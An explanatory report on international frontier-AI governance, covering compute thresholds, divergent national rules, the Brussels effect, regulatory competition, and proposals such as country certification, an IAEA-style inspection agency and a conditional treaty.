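Governments that adopted the same compute threshold could still disagree about which models it covers. If a developer generates 100 private samples of training data and keeps the best ten, the European Commission counts the operations used to generate all 100, while the 2023 US executive order had no rule on this. The Commission does not count the operations used to train a large "parent" model from which a smaller model learns, so the smaller model can gain abilities from the larger one and stay below the threshold.

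The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how little compute a strong model may need. By the usual estimate, its V3 model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet it rivalled leading American models. The law firm Pinsent Masons asked what this means for the EU's threshold. Newsom (2024) had made a similar point in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warning that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as those the bill covered. The 2026 American order uses cyber ability instead of compute, which is closer to the actual danger but harder for a developer to predict before training.

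Governments also regulate AI for different reasons. China requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a provider would get into trouble with the Chinese authorities if its chatbot accurately described the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. That description would not concern American officials who are checking whether chatbots help people hack. European officials might worry more about a recruitment tool that rejects older women.

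The American legal system makes it hard for other governments to know whom to negotiate with. The EU can pass one regulation that binds companies in 27 countries, and undoing it takes a new law. Biden's executive order on AI, by contrast, lasted less than 15 months, and Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. A federal official who promised the EU common rules in 2025 could not have guaranteed that California would follow them.

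Common rules would also need regulators of similar strength. If two governments adopted the same testing rule today, one might enforce it while the other only filed the developer's report. The EU AI Office can order a company to hand over information, while the British institute has experienced testers but depends on developers' consent. The draft bill of June 2026 would have given the American institute $300 million over three years, ten times its current annual budget. Even inside the EU, countries were late to set up the bodies that supervise AI and check products.

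Secrecy prevents governments from relying on each other's findings. The Commission must protect trade secrets and public security when it handles a developer's documents. The new American tests of cyber ability are classified, and earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing the results. If the US government decided that a model was too dangerous to release widely, European officials might hear of the decision without learning which test the model failed. They could not then check whether the same result would matter under EU law.

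The EU delayed its high-risk duties partly because technical standards were not ready in time, according to the preamble to the Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A law may require "adequate" cybersecurity, and a technical standard turns this into a list of things that an engineer can check. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply, a benefit that the code of practice does not offer. Other countries could not adopt the European standards while they were unfinished.

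Finally, governments are afraid of losing investment. Newsom began his message vetoing SB 1047 by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have put California's position as a global centre of innovation "at tremendous risk". Newsom had other objections too, so this fear doesn't fully explain the veto, but the governor of a state with no AI industry would have found the bill much easier to sign.

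### Do European rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can spread without other governments agreeing to them. A company that wants to sell in Europe may apply the European rules everywhere if making two versions of its product is expensive.

Frontier models seem to fit this theory well because training one costs so much. If a developer tests a model for help with biological weapons to comply with EU rules, it has also tested the same model for users in Brazil. The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters. Several leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's code of practice even though their own government had no such rules.

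The theory works less well when a company can withhold a product. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, in September 2024, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the weights of the versions that process images. Meta had complained about an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main concern was probably data protection law, not the AI Act. Still, withholding the models left Europeans with fewer of them and did not extend European rules to the rest of the world.

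Other governments have not copied the EU's model rules closely. South Korea adopted a similar approach to high-impact uses, but it set its threshold at 10^26 operations, as the American states and the FRONTIER Act did. Colorado's 2024 law was one of the American laws most similar to the EU's high-risk rules, but the state has replaced it. California and the EU both require safety frameworks, though this similarity may come more from the companies that invented the frameworks than from EU influence.

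The Brussels effect is most likely for duties that concern the trained model itself, such as tests for severe risks. It is weaker for duties about how a company presents or sells a service, which can easily differ between countries. There is little direct evidence of what developers have changed worldwide because of the EU, and the Commission has had the power to fine them for only four months.

### Does competition weaken the rules?

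The opposite prediction is a race to the bottom, in which governments relax their rules to attract companies or stop them leaving. Several decisions since 2024 fit this prediction. The US dropped its reporting duty, the UK put off its bill, Colorado weakened its law and the EU delayed its high-risk duties.

Lobbying has strengthened the pressure to override state AI laws. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said a patchwork of state laws could harm American competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, claims that overriding these laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

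Competition does not explain all of these decisions. The EU had a practical reason for its delay, since companies could not follow standards that did not exist. It also kept the August 2026 date for fining model developers, most of whom are foreign and could threaten to withhold their products. In Colorado, the pressure came partly from lawsuits.

Many American states have also moved toward regulating AI. California had more AI companies to lose than any other state, and it passed SB 53 a year after the veto. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite CCIA's request for a veto. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. Many of these laws do not concern frontier models, but states would probably not have passed so many if they had expected companies to leave.

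Competition seems to have influenced what kind of law governments pass more than whether they pass one. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their plans and report incidents. Colorado also replaced some testing duties with notices. Disclosure burdens a company less than a rule that could stop a release, and gives it less reason to leave.

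The federal bill could limit such competition within the US. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in the form Trahan outlined in November, no state could attract developers by offering weaker rules on the subjects the act covers, and California could keep any stronger rules. The bill's June draft defined catastrophic risk almost as California's law does, covering events such as a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

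## The argument over small agreements and broad ones

No legislature can set a minimum standard for the whole world the way Congress could for the American states, so governments must choose whom to make agreements with. Scholars disagree about whether a few willing governments should go first or the rules need support from many countries from the start.

### The case for small agreements

The simplest argument for small agreements is that they are faster to reach. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

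The number of countries explains only part of this. The later round covered more subjects, and large groups can agree quickly when their members want the same thing. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). Small groups can also fail to agree. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the US blocked it in the G7 the following year.

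According to Cihon and colleagues, talks about a new technology are especially slow when a few countries have much more at stake than the rest or know much more about it. Both are true of AI. A group of similar countries should therefore reach agreement faster than a mixed group of the same size.

Another argument for starting small is that allies trust each other. Trager and colleagues expect allies to share information more readily and to accept each other's judgement when they can't share their reasons. Experience since 2024 supports this only in part. The British and American institutes soon agreed on common methods, but developers' contracts could limit what the institutes told each other, and in September 2026 the US government asked two companies to withhold new models from the UK.

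Supporters of small agreements also argue that only a few governments matter. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks frontier rules can focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three firms, while each good that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers. Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring more computing power, and says his case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need. DeepSeek's V3 model, which needed relatively little computing power, casts some doubt on this assumption.

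Supporters of a two-country deal would choose different partners depending on whether they give more weight to trust or to the number of leading developers covered. The US and the UK trust each other enough to test models together, but a deal between them does not cover Chinese developers. The US and China host most of the leading developers but trust each other very little.

### The case for broad agreements

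Trager and colleagues see merit in clubs of allies, but warn that countries outside a club may not regard its standards as legitimate or follow them. How much this matters depends on the standard. If the US and China agreed to test every large model their companies train, Kenya's approval would make little difference. A system for reporting incidents, however, would need the help of every country where an AI agent might cause damage.

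Broad agreements also leave developers fewer countries with weaker rules to move to. Trager and colleagues fear a race to the bottom if competing states regulate separately. However, Belfield estimates that a frontier data centre in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, and a company can't quickly move a data centre of that size abroad. Copies of a finished model are much easier to move. This argument for broad agreements is therefore stronger for rules on publishing and using models than for rules on training them.

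Duplication is a practical problem with having many agreements. Cihon and colleagues describe "treaty congestion" in environmental policy, where hundreds of agreements each require meetings, reports and staff. Poor countries and campaign groups have the most trouble keeping up. AI bodies also compete for the same few experts, and Bengio already chairs or co-chairs the writing of both main scientific reports.

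Separate bodies can work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as replacements for older chemicals. These gases warm the climate, and governments took almost three decades to amend the protocol to deal with this.

Finally, broad agreements can give a say to countries that use AI but don't build it, including many of the 118 that UN experts found were in none of seven major initiatives. Exclusion only partly explains their absence. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that most core initiatives began in restricted groups but are open to interested outsiders, and that countries in the global South are building their own regional frameworks. It also finds that Russia, Iran and a few others reject multilateral governance of AI, and that many other UN members are indifferent.

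Broad agreements often attract members by requiring less of them. Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the US could join without a Senate vote, and the US later withdrew anyway. The Council of Europe's negotiators made a similar concession on private companies. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central AI body would probably have to choose between strong rules and broad membership.

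### One organisation or many

Scholars use the term "regime complex" for three or more international arrangements on the same subject that have overlapping memberships and may interfere with each other. Nobody is in charge of all of them. The regime complex for AI consists of the summits, the G7 and OECD schemes, the Council of Europe's treaty, the UN bodies and the Network of safety institutes.

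Some scholars would put one organisation in charge. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Olivia Erdelyi and Judy Goldsmith, proposes an International AI Organisation that would start as a forum for discussing policy and take on more regulation as its support grew. Erdelyi and Goldsmith acknowledge that governments will be reluctant to give up control over decisions or share information about such an important technology.

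A central body can be very powerful. Cihon and colleagues report, for example, that some environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures altogether for fear of breaking the World Trade Organization's rules. But a central body is slow to create and hard to change, and companies that want to influence it need to lobby in only one place. If it turns out badly, it may discourage governments from trying anything better, an outcome Cihon and colleagues consider potentially worse than having many bodies.

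Others would improve the overlapping institutions and agreements that already exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises two such proposals. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect countries to join different groups for different purposes, and think non-binding agreements could lead to firmer ones. Huw Roberts and colleagues would add an expert body to identify common goals and help institutions work together.

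When several international bodies cover the same issue, governments can choose the one that suits them, which is known as forum shopping. When developing countries took up intellectual property at the UN's trade body, richer countries moved the subject to another UN agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the developing countries' protests. Forum shopping can also help weaker groups. Campaigners against landmines left a slow forum and obtained a ban through a new treaty. But the US has led most successful cases, so having many bodies tends to favour governments that are already powerful.

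Cihon and colleagues suggest judging a regime complex by whether its bodies contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps. By late 2026 the AI bodies had coordinated fairly well on methods and terms, such as the OECD's definition of an AI system. They had not filled the most important gaps, since governments still had no shared threshold for severe risk and no way to verify what developers in other countries were doing.

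It is doubtful that a single organisation would have done better. Cihon and colleagues warn that the underlying problem may be geopolitical. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American backing from the start, but a central AI body could not count on that now.

### Do small deals lead to wider ones?

Trade economists have long debated whether deals among a few countries are "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for wider ones, a contrast Jagdish Bhagwati popularized. Suppose Korea and Australia stop taxing each other's kettles. Japanese manufacturers now lose sales in both countries, so Japan may ask to join, and the deal grows. But Korean manufacturers may like facing less competition in Australia and lobby to keep Japan out.

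Cihon and colleagues point out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and many smaller deals eventually came together in the World Trade Organization, though this took decades. This is weaker evidence for starting with two countries than it seems, because the GATT was itself multilateral, and a member that cut a tariff for one country generally had to cut it for all the other members. AI agreements have no such rule, so the US and the UK can share a test result with each other and nobody else.

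Small AI deals are likely to lead to wider ones if existing members benefit when others join. They often would, because each new country with a competent regulator leaves one fewer place to train a dangerous model unsupervised. Newcomers would also need published methods they could adopt and a reason to join, such as access to chips or test results. Trager and colleagues add that the option of going ahead in a small group may make a broad agreement easier to reach, presumably because reluctant governments know they can't stop the others.

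Small deals are more likely to hinder broad ones if members value their exclusivity. Early access to unreleased models is worth less to a government, and harder to keep secure, if many others have it too. Outsiders might also form a rival group with incompatible standards, and governments that have signed one deal may feel less need for another.

The answer may therefore differ by subject. Some methods from the US–UK tests, such as the hacking challenges, spread to the Network, but access to unreleased models did not.

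### What arms control found

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Its clearest finding is that verification matters. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. The programme came to light only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

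Detecting a breach does not ensure that anyone will punish it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can arrive at 12 hours' notice, and member countries can't refuse them. Inspectors found that Syria had kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's veto in the UN Security Council prevented stronger action.

The evidence on starting with two countries is mixed. Under the START treaties, the US and Russia limited their nuclear weapons and inspected each other's sites, and no third country could block a decision. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls by consensus, Russia has blocked updates to the list of controlled goods. But a two-country agreement can fail because of an unrelated dispute. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the latest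 START treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The US also suspended its technology deal with Britain, a close ally, over food standards and taxes.

Larger agreements can also depend on one country. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the US, to limit its nuclear programme, but the US withdrew in 2018. Inspectors confirmed that Iran continued to comply at first, but it gradually stopped as American sanctions increased.

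Wasil and colleagues suggest that a US–China agreement on AI could borrow from START. The comparison works best for training, since large data centres are visible from space, and less well for the resulting software. Five cases are also too few to establish how often small or broad agreements succeed.

### Three designs

The table compares three proposals for going beyond the existing agreements.

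| | Certification of countries | Inspection agency | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins first | A few major players | Allies in the Network of safety institutes | The US and China, ideally with others |
| How a breach is detected | Audits of national laws and regulators | Checks on chips, data centres and training | Model tests, chip tracking and inspections |
| Penalty | Loss of trade in AI products and perhaps chips | Loss of access to advanced chips | The country must pause the model's development |
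| Main objection | Members may not dare to exclude a major power | Leading powers would have to admit inspectors | Tests can't settle which risks are unacceptable |

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies. A country would qualify if it had put agreed standards into law and could enforce them. For example, it might have to require licences for training models with more than 10^24 operations and for running data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the developers, so the organisation would not need to see most of their secrets. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

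Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. If a German carmaker used a model trained in an uncertified country, it could not sell the car to other members. Members could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the scheme and these trade rules would then persuade others to join.

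*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes two versions of certification. In the basic version, each member decides whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into law before it can be certified. Governments usually have to agree to punish an offender, and each would prefer that another bore the cost. Under the strong version, the punishment would be automatic unless governments agreed to prevent it.

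There are precedents in aviation and finance. The US can bar a country's airlines if the country does not meet ICAO's standards. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and the share of countries that comply with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen as a result.

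ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* describes how ICAO monitors countries' safety oversight, audits them and checks that they have fixed any problems. An AI organisation that did the same would find a weak regulator more easily than a single training run that a government chose to hide. Audits can also become political. According to NUP (2026), a publication from a Cypriot university, delegates to the Financial Action Task Force challenge findings and negotiate changes before they adopt a country's report.

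The main difficulty would be enforcing the rules against a major power. If the US lost its certificate, other members would have to give up American models and risk retaliation. Trump has already threatened tariffs over European fines. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left the strong version, other members might abandon it too.

### An agency that inspects

Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not secretly build nuclear weapons. The new agency would grow out of the Network of safety institutes. The institutes would start by evaluating models, governments would agree on safeguards at the summits, and the agency would later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips.

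The agency could keep a register of chips and compare it with what inspectors find. An auditor could also send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, which would protect the developer's secrets.

The comparison with nuclear inspections has a serious weakness. Trager and colleagues point out that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies the declarations of only those countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to start with the leading powers, which have the most to hide. The IAEA also refers violations to the Security Council, where the US and China could veto any action against themselves.

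Withholding chips would not require going through the Security Council, but it would work only on countries that need to import them. The US does not need to, and China is trying to become self-sufficient. The agency would therefore have the most influence over countries with the least advanced AI.

### A treaty with a threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty whose duties would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Safety institutes would set the threshold and test these models during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found a risk unacceptable, the country would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it would need both the US and China to be effective.

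Governments would look for breaches by tracking chip sales through customs and financial records, watching for data centres from a distance, and inspecting sites. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, so a developer could not easily avoid the rules by renting chips.

A conditional treaty might appeal to governments that think severe risks are far off, since they would give up little until those risks appeared. But the testing duties would probably begin at once, and only the duty to pause would depend on what the tests found. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review mostly set their lowest threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B already exceeded all of these in 2024.

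This would rely on the tests for more than they can yet show. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that answers difficult biology questions can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. An institute might therefore have good reason to worry about a model without being able to prove that it was dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues would put the burden on developers to convince the institutes, so an uncertain result could stop a model's development. The US and China would have to accept this for their own leading companies.

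Scholefield and colleagues recognise that governments may agree to such a treaty only after AI has caused visible harm. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of whether harm would lead to agreement. Two months later the US and China agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents, but neither could use it to require the other to pause a model.
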